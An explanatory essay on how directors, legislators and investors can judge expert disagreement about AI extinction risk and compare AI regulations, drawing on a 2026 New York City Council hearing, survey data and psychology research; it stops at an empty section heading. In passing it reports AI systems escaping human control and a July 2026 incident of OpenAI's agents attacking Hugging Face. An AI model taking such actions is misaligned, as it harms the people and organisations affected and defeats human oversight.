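# How non-specialists can judge expert disagreement about AI risk and compare national AI regulations

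## What a non-specialist has to judge

Company directors, legislators and pension trustees now make decisions that depend partly on how dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) is and how governments should regulate it. Most of them are non-specialists, meaning they cannot check the technical claims from their own knowledge. Some specialists think advanced AI could wipe out humanity, while others think it poses no such danger. Governments have also adopted quite different rules. Philosophers have long asked how a layperson should decide in this position, and researchers have studied parts of the question in medicine, law, climate science and forecasting.

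The New York City Council was in this position on October 5, 2026. Former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind told it that the biggest AI companies are racing to build technology they do not know how to control, according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic the month before, said it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control to these AIs" and that extinction could follow. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta replied that their systems already improve people's lives and that they focus heavily on safety. Julie Menin, the Council's speaker, asked each of them to quantify the worst case, and none could, according to Stan's *More likely than not that humanity loses control* (2026). Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said that she did not know, and that it made no difference whether the chance of catastrophe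 was 1%, 10% or 20% because no such level was acceptable, a reply Menin called "flippant at best".

The council members were considering a package of bills, not voting on whether Coxon was right. The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* describes the package, which includes a "kill switch" for rogue AI systems, outside validation of some systems before anyone deploys them in the city, a right for injured people to sue developers in certain circumstances, and a share of any fines for whistleblowers. The case for these proposals depends to very different degrees on whether AI could cause extinction. A kill switch is worthwhile mainly if AI systems do go rogue, and Coxon himself expected it to help only in the short term. A council member who dismisses the extinction risk entirely could still support paying whistleblowers or letting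 injured people sue. Menin asked Coxon to testify and wants the package to pass, so nobody should treat the witness list as a neutral sample of expert opinion.

Dwyer's answer was better than it sounded, at least for her own company. If a 1% chance is already too high, a more precise estimate won't change whether OpenAI should train a model it cannot control. The answer was much less useful to the Council, because its bills have drawbacks, and whether those are worth accepting depends on how likely the harm is and how much each bill would reduce it.

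### The forecast

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. It includes the possibility that AI systems take control permanently and people live on with no say in their future. The loss of control that Coxon describes therefore matters even without the extinction he thinks may follow.

People who follow the subject often ask each other for their P(doom), an informal name for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. They don't all mean the same outcome or the same period. *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate in the field, as putting the chance that AI leads to human extinction within three decades at 10–20%. Coxon's figure is above 50%, but it is for losing control and he attached no date,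 so a reader can't tell from the two figures how far he and Hinton disagree.

Both are subjective probabilities, which express how strongly a person believes something. An insurer's figure for house fires, by contrast, comes from counting fires in similar houses. There is nothing to count for AI and extinction, because we have no record of an earlier civilisation building machines more capable than itself. A subjective probability still need not be arbitrary. The person who holds it should be able to give reasons for it and should revise it when the evidence changes. On questions that resolve quickly, other people can also check whether the things she calls 10% likely happen about one time in ten.

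Checking forecasts against outcomes mostly fails for extinction, because nobody would be left to check if it happened, and survival would barely favour one forecast over another. Suppose one expert puts the risk at 15% over thirty years, another puts it at 1%, and humanity survives. That outcome had a probability of 85% on the first view and 99% on the second, so it favours the lower estimate by a ratio of only about 1.16 to 1.

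The non-specialist therefore has to compare the experts themselves. The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson can justifiably trust one of two conflicting experts more than the other, which he called the novice/two-expert problem. Menin faced this problem. Coxon, who had worked at Anthropic, said that nobody yet knows how to control any AI system. Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, spoke of working relentlessly on the science of reducing the risks. Both had inside knowledge of the company, so choosing the witness with better access would not have settled much. Goldman set out five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use.

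Experts disagree so widely about AI risk that the choice of adviser matters a great deal. When The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, asked five experts whether AI poses an existential risk, three said no. Five people are far too few to show where the balance of opinion lies, but their disagreement shows that two boards that each consult one expert may get opposite answers.

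### The comparison of regimes

A regulatory regime is the set of laws, regulators, penalties and official voluntary commitments that govern AI in one jurisdiction. One company can be subject to several regimes. Bloomberg Government's *AI Risk, Return High Among Corporate Board Priorities* (2026) mentions the European Union's AI Act (parts of which already apply), Colorado's rules on AI in insurance and a New York City law on AI in hiring. In late September 2026, President Trump and the large developers also agreed on voluntary steps that, according to KSAT, largely let the companies police themselves.

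Judging which regime is better involves several questions that call for different kinds of help. For the Council's bill on outside validation, a competent lawyer can answer most questions about what the bill requires and whether a city may require it of a developer based in another state. Whether validation would catch a dangerous system is a prediction, as is the worry that developers would keep products out of New York rather than comply. Some experience can inform these predictions, because other industries, such as pharmaceuticals, have long needed outside approval. Menin's case for the package also rests partly on the prediction that a city law would push the federal government and other jurisdictions to act.

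Non-specialists also have to judge how much harm is worth how much benefit, and who should bear the harm. An AI researcher has no more authority on these questions than a council member, and arguably less, since voters elected the council member to answer them. Dugan reports in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* that Menin asked the companies about a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the world should accept some bad things for the sake of the technology's benefits. Dwyer replied that some risks are clearly unacceptable but that as many people as possible should get the technology.

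Being an authority on one part of the question doesn't make someone an authority on the rest. Coxon knows how Anthropic works from the inside, but that is little help in judging whether a right to sue would make developers more careful or only enrich lawyers. The forecast does affect the comparison, because someone who thinks catastrophe is likely will accept more delay and expense to avoid it. But a person can also prefer one regime to another because of how it handles, for example, discrimination in hiring, without having any view about extinction.

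### Who is deciding, and about what

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Its directors are among the few people whose decisions can change the global risk. They can approve or refuse a training run, hold back a release, or allow outside inspections. Dwyer told the Council that OpenAI should not train models unless it can make an extremely strong case that humans will keep control of them. A board that adopts this rule must judge whether its own engineers' case is strong enough while the company's revenue depends on the answer. Directors can see internal test results that outsiders cannot, which helps, but forecasting the risk is central to their job and they cannot delegate it.

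The board of a company that buys AI is in nearly the opposite position. If a hospital group cancels its chatbot, the odds of human extinction don't change. Bloomberg Government describes such boards deciding which tools to adopt, whether the return justifies the price, how to protect data and what to do about employees who use tools that management never approved. Boards can err in either direction. *Boards Need to Step Up on AI*, a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, contrasts the "clueless board", which has never seriously discussed AI, with the "FOMO board", which chases every opportunity for fear of missing out.

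Even so, the global dispute affects these boards. After Coxon's resignation, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI all said that AI development needs to slow down. A company whose five-year plan assumes a better model every year is in effect betting against a slowdown, even if its directors never discussed it. The same company may face new legal duties because legislators believe the alarming forecasts, and complying will cost just as much if the forecasts turn out to be wrong. A buyer's board therefore needs a view on how governments and suppliers will behave during the dispute, even though it can often do without one on whether AI will end humanity.

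An investor chooses what to hold and how to vote the shares. No bet on extinction can pay out, because nobody would be left to collect, so investors have little reason to adjust their portfolios for it even if they think it quite likely. They can adjust for lesser problems along the way, such as lawsuits, delayed products and new rules. Many companies now warn investors about AI. In the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, the share that disclose AI as a risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 83% in 2025, according to The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026). Executives in its survey most often picked cybersecurity as a significant danger for their own company (58%). Pension trustees are a special case, because a young member's savings have to last well beyond the thirty years that Hinton's estimate covers. A very large shareholder in a frontier developer may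 have some influence on its board, unlike an ordinary saver.

Legislators can impose rules on unwilling companies and settle questions of value on behalf of other people, so they need to assess forecasts of AI risk and compare regulatory regimes more thoroughly than the board of an organisation buying AI does. A national legislature can impose conditions on every developer in the country, while a city council has narrower powers over a technology that crosses state lines, and may reasonably care more about the example it sets than about its direct effect on global risk.

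### What directors know about AI

A frequently cited figure is that 66% of directors say their boards have little or no knowledge of AI. It appears to come from a survey of 695 people that Deloitte ran in January and February 2025, more than a year and a half ago. Deloitte's *Governance of AI* reports the survey, and Marks, Abrash and Probst (2025) summarise it in *Governance of AI*.

McKinsey's *The AI reckoning* gives the same 66% as Deloitte, and the same near-third of boards without AI on the agenda, but attributes both to "a global survey of directors". Axios' *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk* (2026) then calls it McKinsey's survey. The post on CLS Blue Sky Blog credits EY, another consultancy, with a finding that two-thirds of directors say their boards don't know enough about AI. The wording is almost exactly Deloitte's. A director who read all of these could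 easily think that several surveys agree, when there is probably only one.

In a Conference Board survey of 130 executives, 23% called their board highly fluent in AI, 51% called it moderately fluent, and 25% said it had low fluency or none. The same post wrongly presents the 23% as directors describing themselves as fluent. Directors rated themselves more favorably in BCG's *Split Decisions* (2026), where 75% said they understood AI as well as their peers or better, while nearly 40% of chief executives said that boards lack an informed view of how AI is reshaping growth strategy. Neither group is a neutral judge, since chief executives answer to boards, and a director's rating against peers doesn't show how much those peers know. Company disclosures are a more concrete measure. They listed AI expertise for 2.7% of S&P 500 directors in 2025, up from 1.5% in 2021, though companies may well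 leave out knowledge they see no reason to advertise.

Boards discuss AI more than they used to. In Deloitte's survey, 31% of respondents said AI was not on the board's agenda, down from 45% in mid-2024, and 17% said it came up at every meeting. In Protiviti's *The Board's AI Moment* (2026), which surveyed respondents in late 2025, 26% said the board discussed AI at every meeting, 19% said only when management raised it, and 13% said rarely. The difference between 17% and 26% may be partly because the two surveys asked different people. Comparisons within one series are safer, and the most recent comes from the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), a US membership body. Sikora reported in *NACD Quarterly Survey* (2026) that 65% of its public-company respondents named AI among the top issues for their board's next quarter in June 2026, up from 27% in early 2025. He attributes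 much of the concern to cybersecurity after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that is good at finding flaws in software.

Formal rules have come more slowly. In a 2025 survey by Diligent, which sells software to boards, 22% of public-company directors said their boards had formal policies on AI governance or oversight, according to Bloomberg Government. Corporate Board Member's *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce* describes a later survey that Diligent ran with a directors' magazine. In that survey, 82% of directors had used generative AI in their board work within the previous six months, but only 6% reported a formal policy for the board.

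Most of the organisations behind these numbers sell something to boards that feel unprepared.

| Survey | Who answered | When | Sponsor's business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 695 respondents | January–February 2025 | Consulting and audit |
| Protiviti, with BoardProspects | 772 people: 54% independent directors, 36% executives only, 10% both | Last quarter of 2025 | Consulting on AI and risk; a recruitment marketplace for directors |
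| The Conference Board | 130 executives, mostly at US public companies | Published April 2026 | Non-profit think tank with members |
| BCG | 274 board members and 351 chief executives, 76% of all respondents from private companies | March 2026 | Consulting |
| Sikora, for NACD | 132 people on public-company boards | June 2026 | Membership and education for directors |
| Corporate Board Member, with Diligent | 104 US public-company directors | After September 2025 | Director education; board software |

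The interest is clearest in the advice. Protiviti urges boards to make AI a standing agenda item, because it found AI on the agenda of every board meeting at 63% of organisations that perceive high returns from AI, compared with 13% of those that perceive low returns. These figures could mean that discussing AI improves returns, or equally that boards discuss AI more once it produces returns. The respondents also rated their own organisations' returns, and over a third of them were executives who sit on no board.

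These figures all concern AI as a business tool or business risk. A director whom colleagues call highly fluent may know a lot about chatbots, suppliers and data protection but still be a non-specialist when judging whether Coxon's or Hinton's estimate is better.

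## How people without expertise react when experts disagree

A director who hears Coxon predict a loss of control, and then hears an AI company's staff play down the risk, will form some opinion even if she has no good way of choosing between them. Psychologists have studied for decades how laypeople form such opinions, mostly on topics far from AI, such as forged paintings, weather forecasts and dietary salt. Most participants were ordinary American adults answering online, and in some of the experiments they lost nothing by judging badly. Directors have more time, can question the experts and may have to bear the consequences. The findings are therefore more useful as a list of things to watch for in a boardroom than as a prediction of how directors will react.

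### Disagreement and vagueness

People generally prefer experts who give the same vague estimate to experts who contradict each other, even when the estimates span the same range. For example, they would rather hear two advisers both say that a risk is between 1% and 20% than hear one say 1% and the other say 20%. Psychologists call this conflict aversion. Smithson (1999), in *Conflict aversion*, found it in three studies that compared equally believable sources, and participants also thought the conflicting sources were less credible. He suggests that conflict makes people wonder whether the sources are trustworthy. It also forces listeners to disagree with at least one expert, whereas they can agree with two vague experts and remain uncertain.

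The preference was strong when the outcome was good, but people split almost evenly when it was bad. When a bad outcome was very likely, they preferred conflicting sources, presumably because one of the sources then offered some hope. An AI catastrophe is among the worst possible outcomes, so directors may mind hearing experts disagree about it less than the general finding suggests. But conflicting sources lost credibility whether the outcome was good or bad.

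Smithson, Priest and colleagues (2019), in *Ambiguity and Conflict Aversion When Uncertainty Is in the Outcomes*, measured how strongly people prefer unsure experts to experts who disagree. They asked 470 North American adults to imagine running a gallery that had received two collections of 20 artworks, each checked for forgeries by a different pair of experts. For example, one pair was unsure about some works and reported that between 8 and 12 were genuine, while in the other pair one expert said 8 and the other said 12. Participants chose to hire the unsure pair again 65% of the time and the disagreeing pair 35% of the time. When they could see each expert's verdict on every work, the split narrowed to 57% and 43%, which modestly supports asking experts to go through their disagreement claim by claim. With or without those verdicts, participants preferred a pair that agreed on every work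 to both alternatives by more than four to one.

When participants in the gallery experiment had only the two experts' totals, 645 of their 1,880 estimates (34%) matched the lower total, which is the pessimistic one because it means more forgeries, and 429 (23%) fell at the midpoint. Estimates were about as pessimistic when the experts were vague, so uncertainty of any kind seems to have this effect. A council that reasoned the same way about AI would adopt the most alarming estimate it heard. That might be sensible if precautions are cheap, but it is a poor way to estimate how likely the harm is.

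In a second experiment, 556 adults compared companies that sold weather forecasts. One kind of company always predicted either sun or rain and was right about half the time, no better than a coin toss. Participants preferred it, by odds of about 3.6 to 1, to a company that sometimes admitted it had no clear forecast. After they saw the actual weather, the odds were still 2.9 to 1. When the second company did give a definite forecast, it was also right only about half the time, so it was no better a choice, but the first company's extra predictions were no more useful than guesses.

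Companies whose own models disagreed were the least popular. Participants preferred the vague company to the conflicted one by 4.4 to 1 before they saw the weather and by 6.5 to 1 afterwards. They also judged the vague company more accurate, by 6.8 to 1, although Smithson and colleagues had given both kinds of company the same mix of forecasts and outcomes. The choices were hypothetical and did not affect anyone's pay.

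Conflict aversion may matter less once a board has chosen its experts. *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information* reports an experiment in which people chose between options with money at stake. When the alternative was a small certain sum, they treated conflicting odds and vague odds alike, apparently reading 25% from one source and 75% from another as a range. They avoided conflicting odds only when comparing them directly with vague ones. A chair makes that comparison when deciding whom to invite. Two experts who agree that the risk is "highly uncertain" will look like the safer choice, even if two who contradict each other would teach the board more.

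When studies contradict each other, people also tend to conclude that little has been learned. In one experiment, 395 American adults read about two studies of video games and aggression and rated what they added to our knowledge, from 1 (we know less) to 3 (we know more). The average was 2.59 when the studies agreed and 2.17 when the second contradicted the first. Explaining how the studies' methods differed did not change the ratings. Yet we usually learn more from two sound studies that conflict than from either alone, for example that the effect depends on circumstances. Johnson (2023) notes that disputes among scientists seem to make the public more sceptical, or less willing to comply with advice. A legislator who hears P(doom) figures from below 1% to above 50% may decide that the experts know nothing. The experts haven't settled that probability, but they may still agree on things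 that matter to a bill, such as which dangerous capabilities a test can detect.

### What people think causes the dispute

A layperson who thinks experts disagree because some are paid to will probably use their advice differently from one who thinks the subject is hard. In *Public perceptions of expert disagreement*, Dieckmann, Johnson and colleagues (2015) studied which explanations Americans favour, using forecasts as examples. They had 342 people each rate seven of 56 topics, which ranged from whether terrorists would bring down an airliner within six months to the rate of violent crime in 50 years.

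People who had little education, or who said they knew little about a topic, were the most likely to blame expert disagreement on incompetence. Those who rated their own knowledge highly tended to blame financial or ideological bias. People with the most education and cognitive ability were the most likely to attribute the disagreement to the complexity and randomness of the subject.

Directors are mostly well educated, and three-quarters of those in BCG's survey thought they understood AI at least as well as their peers. If they resemble the people who rated their own knowledge highly, they will be quick to suspect bias. The New York hearing showed that they would have some grounds for this, but if every witness has a motive, directors can't use motives to tell which witness is right.

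Dieckmann and Johnson (2019), in *Why do scientists disagree?*, developed a more careful questionnaire and gave it to two samples of American adults, 605 and then 373. Each person read about one real dispute, on dark matter, marijuana, sea level, salt or nanotechnology. The reasons people endorsed fell into three groups: the scientists' methods and competence, their interests and values, and the complexity of the topic. On a scale where 3 meant "sometimes a cause of disagreement" and 4 meant "often a cause", the average ratings for every group of reasons and every topic were between 3.1 and 3.5. The typical respondent therefore found all three kinds of explanation fairly plausible and didn't settle on one.

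These Americans didn't distinguish between an expert using a different method and an expert being less competent, although a highly educated German sample in earlier research did. Dieckmann and Johnson suggest that the Americans may not have imagined that two different methods could both be sound. A director who assumes that only one method can be sound will misread much of the AI dispute. A forecaster who reasons from the history of earlier technologies and an engineer who reasons from tests on current models can reach very different estimates even if both are competent.

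Once Dieckmann and Johnson took account of other traits, education had no effect of its own. People who distrusted science rated all three groups of reasons as more likely, at least for nanotechnology. Conservatives and people who believe in conspiracy theories also gave higher ratings, largely because they trusted science less. Most of these patterns were weaker for salt. Together, the traits explained 19–29% of the variation in ratings for nanotechnology but only 6–14% for salt, perhaps because people have experience of salt. The data are correlations, so the order of cause and effect is partly an assumption.

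Dieckmann and Johnson conclude that people's explanations for expert disagreement depend more on their general attitudes than on their knowledge. The surveys did not ask about AI, but extinction from AI is unfamiliar to most people, which makes it more like nanotechnology than salt. The researchers also think that a layperson checking an explanation will find the most evidence about bias and probably the least about competence. A board can find out in minutes who employs a witness, but judging the quality of her technical work is much harder. The researchers do not know how far blaming bias leads people to reject what an expert says.

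### Whose experts count

Two people can sincerely try to follow the experts and still reach opposite views because they count different people as experts. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and two colleagues studied this in American adults. Participants were far more likely to accept a highly credentialed scientist as an expert if the scientist's position fit their own cultural values (UPI, 2010). Kahan argued that the public does not divide into people who believe science and people who distrust it. On climate change, for instance, each side thinks the scientists it trusts represent the field.

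Some of this could be reasonable, since someone with good independent evidence for a conclusion has grounds to doubt a specialist who rejects it. A patient whose broken arm is visibly bent, for example, may doubt a doctor who calls it fine. But a preference for individual freedom or social order isn't evidence about the climate, or about whether a neural network will pursue goals its makers didn't intend. Kahan's result also counts against trying to solve the novice/two-expert problem by looking at credentials, because people may examine the credentials honestly and still discount them when they dislike the conclusion.

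Opinions on AI vary with whom people trust. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed a nationally representative US survey from 2023. People with more trust in the government were more likely to support regulation of AI, including slowing its development or banning some systems. People who trusted AI companies and the technology were less inclined to support restrictions. The survey did not present respondents with disagreeing experts, so it does not show whether people choose experts to suit their politics. It does suggest that a former regulator and a former technology executive on the same board may trust different witnesses before hearing their evidence.

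### Telling people about a consensus

Researchers have often tested whether telling people what scientists think corrects their misjudgments, usually by showing one group a sentence such as "97% of climate scientists agree" and comparing it with a group that did not see it. Across 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination, one such message raised people's estimate of how far scientists agree by 0.55 standard deviations, and their belief in the scientific claim by 0.12. The average person who saw the message gave a higher estimate of agreement than about 71% of those who did not, but believed the claim more strongly than only about 55% of them.

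A larger experiment on climate change, with 10,527 people in 27 countries, had a similar result. The message corrected many people's misperception of the consensus (by 0.47 standard deviations) but strengthened their beliefs about climate change only slightly (by 0.06 to 0.10). It did not directly increase their support for public action.

Researchers disagree about how much these results matter outside the laboratory. A small average change could matter if an inexpensive message reaches millions of people. Kahan questions whether the effects would last once people encounter competing messages and have identity-based reasons to resist. Participants in an experiment read the message once, with nobody contradicting it, which rarely happens on a contested subject. The experiments are fairly convincing evidence that people can accept that scientists agree without changing their own minds much,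 but much weaker evidence that announcing a consensus would change a legislature's vote.

Experts have no consensus on how likely AI is to cause human extinction. The closest they have come is a one-sentence statement published in 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and signed by hundreds of AI researchers and executives. It calls for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, cite polls in which 70% of US voters agreed with the statement in 2023, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The signatures don't show how many people read the statement and declined to sign, and someone who puts the risk at 1% could sign it, as could someone who puts it at 50%. A briefing that presents the list of signatories as a consensus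 on that likelihood would mislead the board, and directors who later meet a distinguished sceptic will trust the rest of the briefing less.

An audience that hears one expert from each side cannot tell whether the field is split evenly or nine to one, and may well assume an even split. Where there is no consensus, a briefing should describe how expert opinion is spread, including who was asked and how many of them answered.

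### A before-and-after study at Harvard

Kestin and Soares cite those polls in a study that measured how an audience's views on AI risk changed over a single evening. Greg Kestin teaches physics at Harvard, and Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone if companies build it. On March 11, 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on the argument of his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected from colleagues and others, and the audience asked questions for another 13. The speaker and the moderator therefore also measured the event's effect.

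About 180 people attended, and the researchers could match before and after surveys for 89 of them. The main question was how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that companies proceed largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges. The average, calculated from range midpoints, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50% to 70%. This 20-point rise overstates how far people moved, because the ranges are wide and a few people crossing a boundary can shift the median that much. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one and 6 chose a lower one.

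The people who had heard least about the subject raised their estimates most. Among the 15 who had heard only a little, nine raised their estimate, none lowered it, and the average rise was 12 points. The average rise was 10 points among the 31 with moderate familiarity and 3 points among the 32 who had heard a great deal. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it, but these numbers are far too small to show a trend. Confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale for the whole group and by 0.80 among those who had heard only a little.

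It's reasonable for newcomers to change their views more than others, since more of what they hear is new to them. Their rise in confidence is harder to interpret. Kestin and Soares take it as a sign of greater clarity, but hearing mostly one side can also make people surer than they should be. In an experiment on jury trials, people who read both sides' arguments predicted the verdict more accurately, but less confidently, than people who read only one side's. The Harvard event was not purely one-sided, because Kestin raised objections, but Soares answered them and no expert on the other side was there to reply.

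The audience had also chosen to attend an evening event about a book with a very alarming title. Before the talk, their average estimate was 50.5%, about three times the average that AI researchers gave in 2023. The researchers' question was nearly identical but did not ask them to assume unimpeded development. A board required to attend a briefing might change its estimates less than this audience did, or it might change them more because it would include more people who had never thought about the subject. Forty people answered only the first survey, and they may have been less impressed by the talk.

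Without a control group, nobody can say how much of the change came from the arguments. Although the survey was anonymous, some people may have picked a higher range the second time because they guessed what the organisers hoped to see. A group that answered twice without hearing a talk would have helped to separate such effects. A group that heard a sceptical speaker would have been even more useful. If newcomers in that group had lowered their estimates by 12 points and also become more confident, that would indicate that newcomers follow whichever expert they hear first. The Harvard results are compatible both with that explanation and with Soares having good arguments. Their very small p-values only make it unlikely that the rise was due to chance.

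The comparison between newcomers and experts has a less obvious weakness, because Kestin and Soares asked people only after the event how familiar they had been with the arguments. Someone whom Soares had just surprised might decide in hindsight that she had known little, which would by itself make "newcomers" look easier to persuade.

### Errors to watch for in a meeting

The table lists five errors a board or committee can make when its experts disagree. The signs of each error are inferences from the research above, and they don't prove that the error occurred. For example, a committee that reaches the midpoint between two experts through argument may have done nothing wrong, but one that picks the midpoint because it seems fair hasn't weighed the experts. The evidence differs a good deal from one error to the next. Discussion among people who already agree can make several of these errors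 worse.

| Error | Sign in a meeting | Related evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the most confident speaker | Members repeat the one firm figure they heard, and nobody can say what it rests on | People preferred definite weather forecasts that were right half the time to admissions of doubt (Smithson and colleagues) |
| Treating dispute as ignorance | Someone says that nobody knows anything, and the discussion of evidence stops | People thought two studies had added less to knowledge when the results conflicted |
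| Splitting the difference automatically | The minutes record a figure halfway between two experts and give no reason for weighting them equally | Real but less common than one might expect: 23% of estimates in the gallery experiment, fewer than took the pessimistic figure |
| Following one's camp | Members ask who funds a witness only when they dislike her conclusion | Americans more readily saw a scientist as an expert if he or she shared their values (UPI) |
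| Dismissing the subject | The chair postpones the item without saying what would bring it back, or a joke about science fiction ends the discussion | Indirect: sources lose credibility when they conflict (Smithson), but that is some way short of ignoring the subject |

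## Reading the experts' risk estimates

A director who looks up expert estimates of AI risk will quickly find figures from well under 1% to 70%. Many of them don't contradict each other, because they concern different events, different periods or different assumptions. She can usually work out what an estimate means, without any technical knowledge, by checking seven things:

1. which outcome it covers
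2. by when the outcome would happen
3. what it is conditional on
4. whom the researchers asked
5. who answered
6. whether the figure is a mean or a median
7. how far apart the individual answers are

### The main sources

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed authors from leading AI conferences and journals four times since 2016. It published the latest results in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, but collected the answers in December 2024. The opinions are therefore almost two years old and predate the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. The survey's best-known question is how likely future advances in AI are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói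 félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report. The median was 5% in the 2023 survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has produced two further sets of estimates. In 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which domain experts debated the risks with superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accuracy in earlier tournaments. The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly questions several hundred AI experts, about 60 superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers LEAP's ninth wave of questions, from May and June 2026.

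For the fourth project, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous estimates and reasons over several rounds and can revise them after seeing other experts' answers.

| Source | When people answered | Who answered | Outcome and deadline | Result |
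|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, ninth wave | May–June 2026 | AI experts | AI kills over 10% of people within five years; by 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| Delphi study | September–November 2025 | 34 to 163 specialists per risk | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm; by September 2030 | Mean of at least 10% for 18 of 24 risks; the highest was 21.5% |
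| AI Impacts, fourth survey | December 2024 | AI researchers (1,580 in the whole survey) | Extinction or similar disempowerment; no deadline | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| History: AI Impacts, third survey | 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | The same | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| History: tournament | 2022 | 88 superforecasters, 29 AI experts | AI causes human extinction; by 2100 | Medians 0.38% and 3% |
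| History: tournament | 2022 | Superforecasters and AI experts | AI kills over 10% of people within five years; by 2100 | Medians 2.1% and 12% |

The tournament ended shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its median estimates are poor evidence of what the participants think now. They still show how far two careful groups can differ on identical questions. The groups' accuracy on questions that have since resolved hasn't settled which group to believe about extinction.

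Journalists more often quote individuals. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems follow human intentions, gave a widely repeated figure in September 2026. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports that this was his personal view, not the company's, and that he called the risk from today's models low. Smartmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* takes two more figures from interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research filmed with current and former staff of AI companies. The table below also draws on NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) and, for the two oldest figures, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

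| Person | Figure | Outcome | Deadline | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Within the next decade | None stated |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Extinction | None reported | None reported |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Extinction | None stated | None stated |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI (second-hand report) | 70% | Extinction | Within three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |
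| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% | AI kills all humans | "Potentially within a decade" | None reported |
| Yoshua Bengio, Turing Award winner (2023) | 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" | None quoted | None quoted |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 10–25% | Something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" | None quoted | None quoted |

Most rows have gaps that a reader can't fill by guessing. For example, Bengio's 20% might be the probability of extinction or of a disaster from which humanity recovers.

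### Which outcome

Researchers use "catastrophic" for events of very different sizes. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) reserve the word for harm to roughly 10% of the world's population, from which civilisation could eventually recover. LEAP's threshold for a global catastrophe is also 10% of humanity, or more than 800 million deaths. In the Delphi study, an event was catastrophic if it caused a little over one million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, about a thousandth of the world's annual output. A severe cyberattack could cause such a loss without killing anyone.

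Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. They also included harms that are hard to quantify, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide, so two specialists who both said 15% may have had different disasters in mind.

NDTV puts Hinton's 10% chance that AI kills everyone next to a 10% chance of catastrophic harm from the Delphi study. It explains the study's lower threshold, but a reader who remembers only the two percentages will think the experts agree. The study's specialists also gave each of 18 risks at least a 10% chance, not a single 10% estimate for all of them, and nobody asked them how likely it was that at least one would turn catastrophic. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a probability of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe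 would be 1 − 0.9<sup>18</sup>, or about 85%. But they are probably far from independent, since the same dangerous system could cause several of them. The overlap could be so great that the combined chance is barely above 21.5%, the estimate for the most likely single risk.

In LEAP, the same panel of experts gave very different estimates depending on how severe the event had to be. The median expert gave a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. For an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2050, the median was 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. A newspaper could accurately report that experts think an AI disaster is more likely than not, or that they think it quite unlikely, depending on which event it counts as a disaster.

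A smaller but very common mistake is to read the answers to AI Impacts' question as the chance of extinction alone. When the 2023 results came out, headlines reported a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recalls. But the question asked researchers for the probability of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The figure for extinction alone should be lower, though the combined answer doesn't show by how much.

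### By when

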